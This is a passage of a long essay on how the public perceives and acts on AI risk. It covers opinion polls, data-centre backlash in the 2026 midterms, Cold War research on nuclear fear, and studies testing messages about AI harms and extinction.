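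Quinnipiac's figures on harm and good also barely moved between March and September. If opinion of AI soured over the year as a whole, as Gallup found, much of that change may have come before the spring, well before the chief executives called for a slowdown. This is only a guess, because the three pollsters asked different questions.

Fear that AI could end humanity grew among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 per cent and 44 per cent by September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar split in a poll taken later that month, in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI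 very serious.

Liberals and conservatives saw the same advances in AI, so the advances alone can't explain why only liberals became more afraid. Conservatives may have followed President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. Or liberals may have been more worried about everything while Trump was in office. Saad found in October that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, which slightly supports the second explanation.

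Worry about AI rose in Britain too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September after a week of warnings. Britons don't vote in American elections, so American party politics can't be the only cause of the worry.

### Data centres and the midterm campaign

By July 2026, before the chief executives' warnings, journalists were asking whether anger about data centres would decide the midterm elections. Mathis (2026) noted in *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* that the anger did not follow party lines and that both parties were unsure how to respond. According to the research firm Heatmap Pro, public opinion on data centres had moved by 49 points in nine months.

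In 40 per cent of races, candidates listed AI and data centres among the issues on their websites, according to a *Washington Post* count described in Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About*. That put the subject ahead of manufacturing, Israel and racism, and just behind guns. The *Post* made the count before the September warnings.

This is less attention than it sounds, because a website has room for dozens of issues and a candidate loses nothing by adding one more. The competition between issues that Hilgartner and Bosk describe is much fiercer for a thirty-second advertisement or the opening question of a debate. A race could also count if only some of its candidates mentioned AI.

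Candidates also meant different things by the issue. Democrats made up 84 per cent of those who raised data centres and 90 per cent of those who wrote about AI's harms in general, while Republicans made up 76 per cent of those who wrote about China and national security. (Gizmodo words these figures confusingly, but each pair adds up to 100, so they seem to be the parties' shares of the candidates who raised each subject.)

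On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after campaigning against data centres, among other things. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

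Yet Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Mills's magazine that only 1 per cent of voters in his post-election poll said AI drove their vote, the lowest of any option. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), based on exit polls, reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both findings could be true, because voters who considered data centres a major factor might still have named prices as their main reason.

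Data centres did not face this competition in the local contests, because they were the only issue on the ballot. This is probably why an issue at the bottom of Buchanan's list won almost everywhere it had its own ballot.

It is harder to tell whether anyone lost a seat in Congress because of data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member on their record and statements about AI, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were strong supporters of the industry. But Republicans lost seats for many reasons that year. To attribute the losses to AI, we would need to know whether supporters lost more often than other Republicans in equally close districts.

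### After the vote

In the weeks after the election, political attention went mostly to data centres. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, describes experts discussing what the new majorities might do about electricity bills, water and noise. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, says Democrats won on promises to rein in AI companies. Voters in Buchanan's poll also wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies.

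Warnings about losing control of AI also continued. Amodei published his proposals for a law in November, and Burnham spoke at the end of the month. Pollsters kept asking about AI too. On 20–23 November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether AI was advancing too quickly, whether it needed more regulation, and whether a cyberattack had caused recent air traffic outages. If investigators ever traced such an outage to an AI system, it would be a much better focusing event than the attack on Hugging Face.

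A month is too short to tell whether the public has lost interest. On Downs's theory, interest could fade once people learn what they would give up by slowing AI down. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, already warned in November against a nationwide ban on data centres, because some places want the economic development.

### Danger, leaders or the building next door

Public attention does not seem to depend only on how dangerous AI is. Between 2023 and 2025, the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled several times by METR's measure, yet the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell by nine percentage points. More capable AI is not necessarily more dangerous, but most people who warn about extinction think it is. G. Ray Funkhouser found a similar mismatch in 1960s news, where coverage of the Vietnam War and of urban riots peaked before the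 events themselves did.

Warnings from AI leaders don't always draw public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" barely increased after the warnings of 2023, but most Americans followed those of 2026. This may be because rival chief executives had by then agreed to ask for limits on themselves, or because the attack on Hugging Face gave them a concrete example. Amodei cited the attack as one of his reasons for speaking out, so polls taken afterwards can't separate its effect from that of the warning.

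Local grievances have produced the clearest action, and they began before the September warnings. But people can care about data centres without thinking about AI. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and complained that nobody works in them. Some worried about surveillance. Others saw no need for new ones because Netflix and satellite navigation already worked well enough.

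Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw data centres. He believes executives' earlier warnings about job losses and other risks had strengthened those anxieties. Mamo heard a vaguer worry from voters, who felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". On these accounts, voting on a data centre lets people act on fears they cannot vote on directly.

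One person can have several of these worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), is most concerned about losing his job, and can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A poll would record that he was worried, but not whether the trucks, the film or the news had made him so.

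Researchers could learn more by comparing people who happened to answer the same survey just before and just after an unexpected event, such as another attack by AI agents. They could also compare towns where a company has proposed a data centre with similar towns where none has. If people near the proposed site became more afraid of losing control of AI, the local dispute would be drawing attention to the larger danger. If only their worry about electricity bills grew, a politician could satisfy them by moving the data centre elsewhere.

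## How did the public live with the threat of nuclear war?

During the Cold War, most Americans believed that a nuclear war could happen and would probably kill them. They kept working and raising children, and told pollsters that the economy concerned them more. Their response is the closest precedent for the public's calm about AI, and psychologists and historians have studied it for decades.

### A friend with cancer

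The social psychologist Susan Fiske began *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) by describing a friend with cancer, who stood for the average American living with the threat of nuclear war. The friend had a one in three chance of dying from the cancer. She understood the diagnosis but thought about her death mostly in the abstract, and she talked more about missing the city than about missing the people in her life. When asked, she said she was afraid. She believed she couldn't change her odds, joined no organisations and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave, while others said she was denying reality.

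Fiske drew on more than 50 studies, the earliest from 1945. Most people thought a nuclear war was fairly unlikely within ten years. But people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of one in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. Few expected to survive it. The share of Americans who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40 per cent in the 1950s to about 70 per cent in the early 1980s. Ruth, who puts the risk at one in ten, thinks she is in much less danger than these people thought they were.

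When interviewers asked people to describe a nuclear war, they talked about ruined buildings and barren land more than about dead or injured people. Their answers contained about twice as much abstract description ("Nobody left") as concrete description ("Buildings on fire. Screaming"). Survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering.

Most people told interviewers that nuclear war frightened them, but they seldom thought about it. Seventy-seven per cent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union froze its own, yet most did nothing to bring one about, not even sign a petition. Americans' answers about AI look very similar. Nine in ten favour guardrails, but hardly anyone names AI as a priority.

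As with AI, how much worry pollsters found depended on how they asked. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) collects polls from the 1980s. In September 1983, 59 per cent of Americans said the possibility of nuclear war worried them "a lot". But in a 1981 poll, only 18 per cent said they frequently thought and worried about it, while 47 per cent said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. The 1983 pollsters read out several problems and asked about each, so people may have been describing how they felt once somebody raised the subject.

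The 47 per cent who said they put nuclear war out of their minds may not all have been pushing away a frightening thought. The poll's only other answers were worrying frequently and not worrying because war was unlikely, so people who were concerned but didn't think about it very often had no better option.

### Did the question hide people's concern?

Even in 1983, a tense year, an average of only 9 per cent of people chose nuclear war as the country's top concern in the polls that Powell collected, far fewer than chose the economy and jobs. Perhaps the usual survey question produced this low figure. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) discusses nuclear war and open-ended questions together.

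Krosnick later helped test how much the wording of the question matters (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011, *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*). In September 2009, 906 Americans each answered, in their own words, one of four versions of the question. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer first.

| What people had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
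|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10 | 25 | 2 |

The usual wording, in the first row, missed much of the concern about the climate, apparently because people saw it as a problem for the world and for later. It missed almost no concern about nuclear weapons. A telephone survey two months later gave much the same result. Some people who answered "terrorism" or "war" may have meant nuclear weapons, but on the last version all three answers together came to 17 per cent, less than the climate alone.

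Pollsters could easily repeat this experiment for AI. Two per cent of Americans named technology or AI when Pew asked what candidates for Congress should discuss, but that question also directs people towards the country's present problems. If 20 per cent named AI when asked about the world's future, Pew's low figure would mainly mean that people see AI as a problem for later. If the share stayed at 2 per cent, AI would be more like nuclear weapons, which people call dangerous when somebody mentions them but otherwise rarely think about.

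### Who acted

According to Fiske, antinuclear activists were only somewhat more opposed to nuclear weapons than the average American, and many had done no more than write to a member of Congress and give some money. But they thought about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and pictured it in detail, with dismembered bodies and miles of rubble. They also believed that citizens working together could prevent it.

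Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they could survive one. The activists thought the reverse. Each group worked on the part of the problem it thought it could affect. Most people thought they could affect neither part, and did nothing. The survivalists thought war was likely but said they weren't worried, so fear can't be necessary for action.

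These findings fit the theory that people act on a threat when they think they can do something useful. But the evidence comes from surveys, which can't show what caused what. Someone who joins a campaign hears a lot about burning cities and meets people who are sure that protest works, so activism may produce the vivid images and the confidence as well as result from them.

In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), Fiske argued that the public's inaction was unsurprising, because people respond to most political issues this way and few do anything political beyond voting. She also thought inaction was not irrational if people were right that their protests would change nothing.

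Fiske warned her fellow researchers, many of whom were active on the issue, not to assume that everyone secretly shared their alarm. People who work on AI risk could easily make the same mistake about Ruth.

### Were people numb?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and concluded that they had carried on by shutting down their feelings, which he called psychic numbing. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer explains how Lifton extended the idea to everyone who lived under the threat of nuclear war. Lifton thought people can accept their own deaths partly because their children, their work and the natural world will outlast them. A nuclear war could destroy all of these, and he thought people deaden their feelings about the threat because they can't face that.

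In *Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the communication researchers Sandman and Valenti advised antinuclear campaigners against trying to frighten people. The movement's most famous speaker, Helen Caldicott, used to describe what a nuclear warhead would do to the place where her audience was sitting, in a speech insiders called the "bombing run". One evening a listener interrupted it to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" Sandman and Valenti argued that most Americans were already numb with terror, and that frightening them further would only make them more numb. They wanted campaigners to appeal to anger, love and hope instead, and to give people something to do.

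Sandman and Valenti called their view a "wager" and admitted that most research on frightening messages contradicted it, finding that the scariest messages worked best. But they argued that researchers had tested these messages on people who weren't very afraid to begin with, such as schoolchildren hearing about tooth decay, and never on people numb with terror.

The trouble with this theory is that numb people and uninterested people behave the same way. Sandman and Valenti ruled out lack of interest because polls showed that Americans knew the threat was dire, but people can know that and still not think about it much. Some therapists found deep anxiety about nuclear war in their patients, but Fiske doubted that these patients were typical and noted that nobody had yet interviewed a representative sample of the public in this way.

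Powell describes a study of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984 which suggests that worry and hopelessness have different effects. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics than other students. Those who thought humanity would probably be annihilated were less inclined to take part and more likely to feel worthless. Students who worried a lot were no more likely than others to despair. These are only correlations, but they support Sandman and Valenti's emphasis on hope more than their concern about frightening people.

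### Why the fear came and went

Boyer found a more basic problem with psychic numbing. It can't explain why public concern about nuclear weapons rose and fell so much, since the weapons existed throughout the period. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did. In 1969, when Gallup asked for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

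The 64 per cent figure shows that a public can rank a threat to civilisation first, though some of those people may have had ordinary war in mind. People at that time saw signs of the danger in their daily lives. Radioactive strontium from bomb tests turned up in wheat and milk in 1959, and schools held air-raid drills. In 1961 the government distributed 35 million copies of a booklet on civil defence.

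In September 1963 the US Senate ratified a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and public concern fell sharply. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came to its 1964 convention. Yet the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and both it and the Soviet Union kept building more powerful weapons.

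Boyer thinks the 1963 test ban treaty made the danger seem smaller and, by moving the tests underground, left nothing for television to show. Officials were also promising a golden age of nuclear power, and strategists said the weapons existed only to prevent a war. Then Vietnam dominated the news and the peace movement. When the board of SANE, the main American campaign against nuclear weapons, met in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on the agenda, and the other items were about Vietnam and related matters. Student radicals who went to organise people in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

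Because so many causes were at work, nobody can say how much each one mattered. Some of the calm was also reasonable. Relations with the Soviet Union improved after 1963, so war may have become less likely even as the weapons became more destructive. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, a study of about 200 poll questions asked since 1944, found that Americans' concern about a third world war rose during international crises and fell in quiet periods. People seem to have judged the danger by how likely leaders were to use the weapons rather than by how many weapons there were.

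### What one film could do

Concern rose again in the early 1980s. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film that showed a nuclear attack and its effects on the people of Kansas. Campaigners hoped the film would bring in recruits, while others feared it would leave viewers in despair. Researchers ran dozens of studies on how it affected viewers.

Fiske reports that people thought about nuclear war more after the film and became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Some also became more worried. But the extra attention faded after several weeks. People who hadn't watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, so the publicity around it probably mattered more than the film itself.

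Several studies found that the film did not change people's views on arms control or defence spending, how likely they thought a war was, or whether they thought they could do anything about it. Some people telephoned antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information, but Congress and the White House did not receive a flood of letters. Fiske's explanation is that drawing attention to an issue strengthens whatever people already think and feel about it. Most Americans already supported a nuclear freeze and felt powerless, and the film gave them no reason to feel otherwise.

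Powell's polls also suggest that the film had little effect on worry. The share of Americans who said that nuclear war worried them a lot was 51 per cent in June 1983, 59 per cent in late September and 60 per cent in December. Nearly all of the rise came before the film, perhaps because a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. In one December poll, 18 per cent named nuclear war as the country's top concern, twice the average for the year, but 52 per cent named the economy.

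The film may have had more effect on President Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell believes it helped change Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons, which he later negotiated to reduce. The diary shows only that the film upset him, and the Soviet Union had a new leader by the time of those negotiations. Still, if a film can change policy by moving one powerful viewer, its most important effect will not show up in polls of the public.

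### How far the comparison holds

Most of this evidence is about Americans during the Cold War. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) searched for research published since then and found 256 suitable articles. They concluded that interest was growing again, but that researchers did not yet form a coherent community and had made only limited progress beyond one-off studies. They mapped the research rather than combining its results, so their review doesn't show whether Fiske's description of the average citizen is still accurate.

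More recent evidence is consistent with people thinking nuclear war likely without ranking it among their main concerns. In October 2024, 32 per cent of Americans said that a nuclear war was likely within three years, according to Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans*. Yet the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), a report on how to make people care about disarmament, says that nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among the public's concerns. The two sources are eight years apart, and Russia invaded Ukraine in between, so concern may have risen.

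Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and survivors could describe what happened. AI has caused no comparable disaster, which should make one harder to imagine, although most Americans pictured nuclear war only vaguely even with a real example. The lack of a precedent also makes the danger easier to doubt. Nobody seriously disputed that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities, whereas serious researchers do dispute that AI could destroy civilisation. A person who is calm about AI may find the forecasts unconvincing, but disbelief hardly explains the calm of someone in 1983 who expected to die in a nuclear war.

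Americans had a visible enemy to fear in the Soviet Union, which also gave them a reason to keep their weapons. They supported a nuclear freeze by both sides but opposed one by the United States alone. There is no such enemy with AI, but President Trump's argument that America must compete with China could also give people a reason to keep developing it. Campaigners for slower AI development may therefore find it much easier to win support for an agreement between rivals than for a pause by one country.

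People use AI, unlike warheads, for everyday tasks such as writing practice questions for a chemistry class, which probably makes it harder to fear. Boyer thinks the promise of cheap nuclear power and new medical treatments softened the image of the bomb in the 1960s. His evidence is mostly speeches and magazine articles, which show what Americans heard about the atom better than how they felt about it. This would be a weaker version of the same effect, since a power station is a different object from a bomb. The chatbot that Ruth likes and the systems that Amodei warns about come from the same few companies, so her good experience of one could easily affect how she feels about the other.

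Another difference could make calm about AI riskier than calm about nuclear war was. Apart from accidents, a nuclear war required somebody to order an attack, so people had some reason to relax when the superpowers were getting on. The companies warn about AI systems that act without orders. If they are right, the danger could grow steadily through months in which nothing alarming happens, and a public that becomes concerned only in a crisis would notice too late.

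However, people may have more influence over AI than they had over missiles. A small group of experts with access to secret information worked out nuclear strategy, and most citizens could not follow the debate. AI companies need customers and sites for data centres, and opponents of data centres won almost every local vote in November 2026. A belief that they could make a difference was one of the main things that distinguished antinuclear activists from other people, so these victories might encourage people to try to influence AI in other ways.

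Fallout in milk brought the arms race into people's homes. The 1963 test ban treaty dealt with the fallout but not with the arms race, and the public relaxed anyway. With AI, people have been moved to act by data centres near their homes and chatbots that harm children. Governments could solve both problems without making a more powerful AI any easier to control, and voters might then feel, as Americans did in 1963, that the worst was over.

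## What changes how people feel about AI risk and what they do?

Even if a good argument raised Ruth's estimate of the danger, she might still put the health service first and write to her MP only about buses. Researchers who test messages about AI often measure only one of belief, priority and action, but the evidence suggests that a change in one often doesn't lead to a change in the other two.

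### A contest between eighteen messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

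This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. When pollsters ask for a rating of each message separately, many people give nearly everything a high mark. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Suppose that 100 people see the same four messages and answer like this (the numbers are invented):

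| Message about | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Extinction | 5 | 50 | −45 |

In the real test, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of Americans, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children all did about equally well, so their exact wording hardly mattered.

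The scores in the table always add up to zero with this method, so some messages will score below zero even if every one of them would get people to sign a petition. Everyone has to call one of the four messages the worst, whether they would sign after reading any of them or would never sign anything. If the jobs message persuaded 30 people in 100 to sign and the extinction message persuaded 28, the extinction message could still finish far behind. The test shows which message people prefer, but not how much a campaign would lose by using another.

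Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, its average would have been about zero. Surveying more people would not have solved this problem, because it would only have measured responses to the same messages more precisely.

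Trippenbach and colleagues work for the campaign agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they also favour campaigns about everyday harms, and they wrote the competing messages.

### Saying and doing

People are not always good at predicting what will move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, of messages to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. In the trial, adverts that told people what to do and showed the damage from climate change got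 the strongest response. Clicking on an advert is a very small action, but it is actual behaviour rather than a stated intention.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. Giving people information changed their attitudes but did not seem to explain their actions. If messages about AI risk work in the same way, we can't infer much from a change in someone's beliefs about whether they will sign a petition.

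One trial has combined messages about AI with a real action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the results as an index on which environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

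An index like this shows the order of the topics more clearly than the size of the differences between them. If the researchers gave the most effective topic 100 and a topic with no effect 0, then topics that raised willingness by 7 points and 1 point would score 100 and 14. Topics that raised it by 0.7 and 0.1 points would get the same scores, but those effects would be too small for a campaign to notice. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but this overall figure doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

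The firmest result so far is that messages about extinction came last in both the United States and Britain, even though the researchers used different methods. The ranking of the other themes depends on which ones are tested together. Jobs came first in the United States, where the test included no messages about the environment, but well behind the environment in Britain.

### An evening at Harvard

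A talk has more room for an argument than a short message does. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to hear one by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

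*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. They chose from ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers, ranked from lowest to highest, so it could move from 50 to 70 when only a few people changed their minds.

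People who were new to the arguments changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher range afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower range and none gave a higher one. The experts may have already known the arguments, or they may have found the objections more convincing, but ten people are too few to tell.

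The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was already 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The same talk might bore or annoy people who would never have chosen to go.

The survey had no control group either, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on black holes. People often change their answers when asked the same question twice, but if that were the only cause, about as many estimates should fall as rise. Here 29 rose and 6 fell, so something about the evening probably raised them. It could have been the arguments, or a wish to agree with the speaker, who had just talked for an hour and was one of the two people running the survey.

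The evening had less effect on priorities, partly because nearly everyone already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Nobody had to rank AI against healthcare, as voters do in other polls. Kestin and Soares did not measure any action or follow people up, so the effect may have worn off soon afterwards.

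### Something that really happened

A real incident may persuade people who distrust a forecast. The evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes how focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI in July and August 2026. In July, participants were told to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

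By August, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, and the researchers told participants about it instead of citing the executives. Most had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

The comparison was not a proper experiment, because the researchers changed other parts of the script too. In the August version, they added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and they called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Focus groups are also too small to show how many Americans would react this way. But the result fits the older research in which people feared what they could picture. It also suggests that the October 2025 message test, which took place before the attack, may understate how well a warning about catastrophe would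 do now.

The story had a clearer effect on what people believed than on what they wanted. In July, the groups already supported six proposed rules for AI, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" but liked particular rules, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents. A campaign may not need to frighten people just to get them to support such rules in polls. It might need to frighten them to make the rules a higher priority than grocery prices, but Engagious did not test that.

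Psychologists can also make a danger feel closer without a real incident. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives in which a policy risk had come true. In two experiments, one on science funding and one on cyberattacks on satellites, the risk felt closer to people who wrote such a story than to people who read an expert's account, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

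Although the two risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Feeling that a danger is close apparently doesn't determine what people want done about it. Similarly, Menon and Zhang found that earlier dates for job losses did not increase support for policies. Neither experiment was about AI risk. A system like this could give Ruth a clear picture of a disaster, but it could do so equally well for one that will never happen.

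Films can do something similar. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth* among those that mobilised the public, but studies of viewers are less encouraging. The extra attention that *The Day After* brought to nuclear war faded within weeks. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found in 2010 that *An Inconvenient Truth* made people more concerned and more willing to cut their emissions, but a month later this willingness had not necessarily led them to do so.

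People's priorities can also change without a change in their concern or intentions. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial in which reading an article made Britons more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. It did not measurably change how concerned they were about climate change or what they intended to do.

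### Does frightening people help?

In Tannenbaum and colleagues' 2015 review, frightening health messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour on average, which is more encouraging for campaigners. Such messages also seem to work better when they recommend a one-time action, such as getting a vaccine, than an ongoing one, according to *Misinformation lingers in memory*. A frightening message about AI might therefore get Ruth to sign a petition but not to spend years in a campaign.

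Individual messages can still go wrong. *Misinformation lingers in memory* also describes an experiment in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened people's belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think these messages make people defensive and change behaviour only in rare cases. Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many had a tetanus jab.

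Tannenbaum's review did include behaviour, so the evidence for health messages in general is stronger than that. But that evidence may not carry over to AI, because people have nothing like a vaccine to protect themselves from AI risk.

### Present harms or extinction

Campaigners disagree about which danger to talk about first. In *AI in on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) describe a small movement divided between people who work on present harms and people who want to prevent extinction. They estimate that civic groups working on AI safety receive less than 0.1 per cent of global AI funding, so these groups have little money to waste on messages that don't work.

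Those who would lead with present harms can cite both message tests, as well as what people have done. According to the LessWrong post, about 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair, because neighbours can win a planning dispute in months, whereas nobody expects one march to stop AI development.

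A petition that warns of extinction can also attract signatures. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which called for federal safety laws, had 29,455. But signing online takes seconds, and without a version that opened with jobs or children to compare it with, we can't tell whether mentioning extinction helped.

The LessWrong post also says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, and attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, say that this concern held steady at around 60 per cent. The two sets of figures probably come from different questions, and they are poor evidence that warnings of extinction have put people off.

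The other argument for focusing on present harms is that a narrow campaign can lead to broad laws. A coroner partly blamed online content for the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl, and her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the material she saw. Anger about chatbots that harm children could likewise lead to safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help guard against a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this is "not guaranteed" and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

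People who want to state the extinction risk plainly worry mainly that the public might relax once a smaller complaint is settled, as it did after the 1963 test ban treaty, while the larger danger remains. For example, if voters oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills, the company can satisfy them by building its own power station.

They also argue that it is dishonest for a campaigner who believes everyone may die to talk only about water use, because this hides the main reason for the campaign. People who find out may feel tricked. This argument does not apply to everyone who talks about present harms. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* quotes an activist who wants AI to resonate as an issue "affecting people's material lives", and many such activists campaign because of those effects.

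The best evidence that a plain warning can produce action comes from the campaign group ControlAI. Its three staff used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly. The LessWrong post, which argues for the other side, concedes this. But parliamentarians can propose laws, so they have less reason than Ruth to feel powerless.

A plain warning also needs to include an explanation of the danger. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, launched a public campaign with a video meant for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) complained that the video never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone, and that viewers hardly needed persuading that extinction would be bad. Another user replied that plenty of people already knew the idea and distrusted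 the companies. Neither user had any data on viewers.

Who gives the warning probably matters. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is. This could be why the conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by the fears of AI executives, although they may have had other reasons to distrust the executives. Party politics could also weaken the effect of a warning. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, from an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, that politicising AI makes it less likely to mobilise people.

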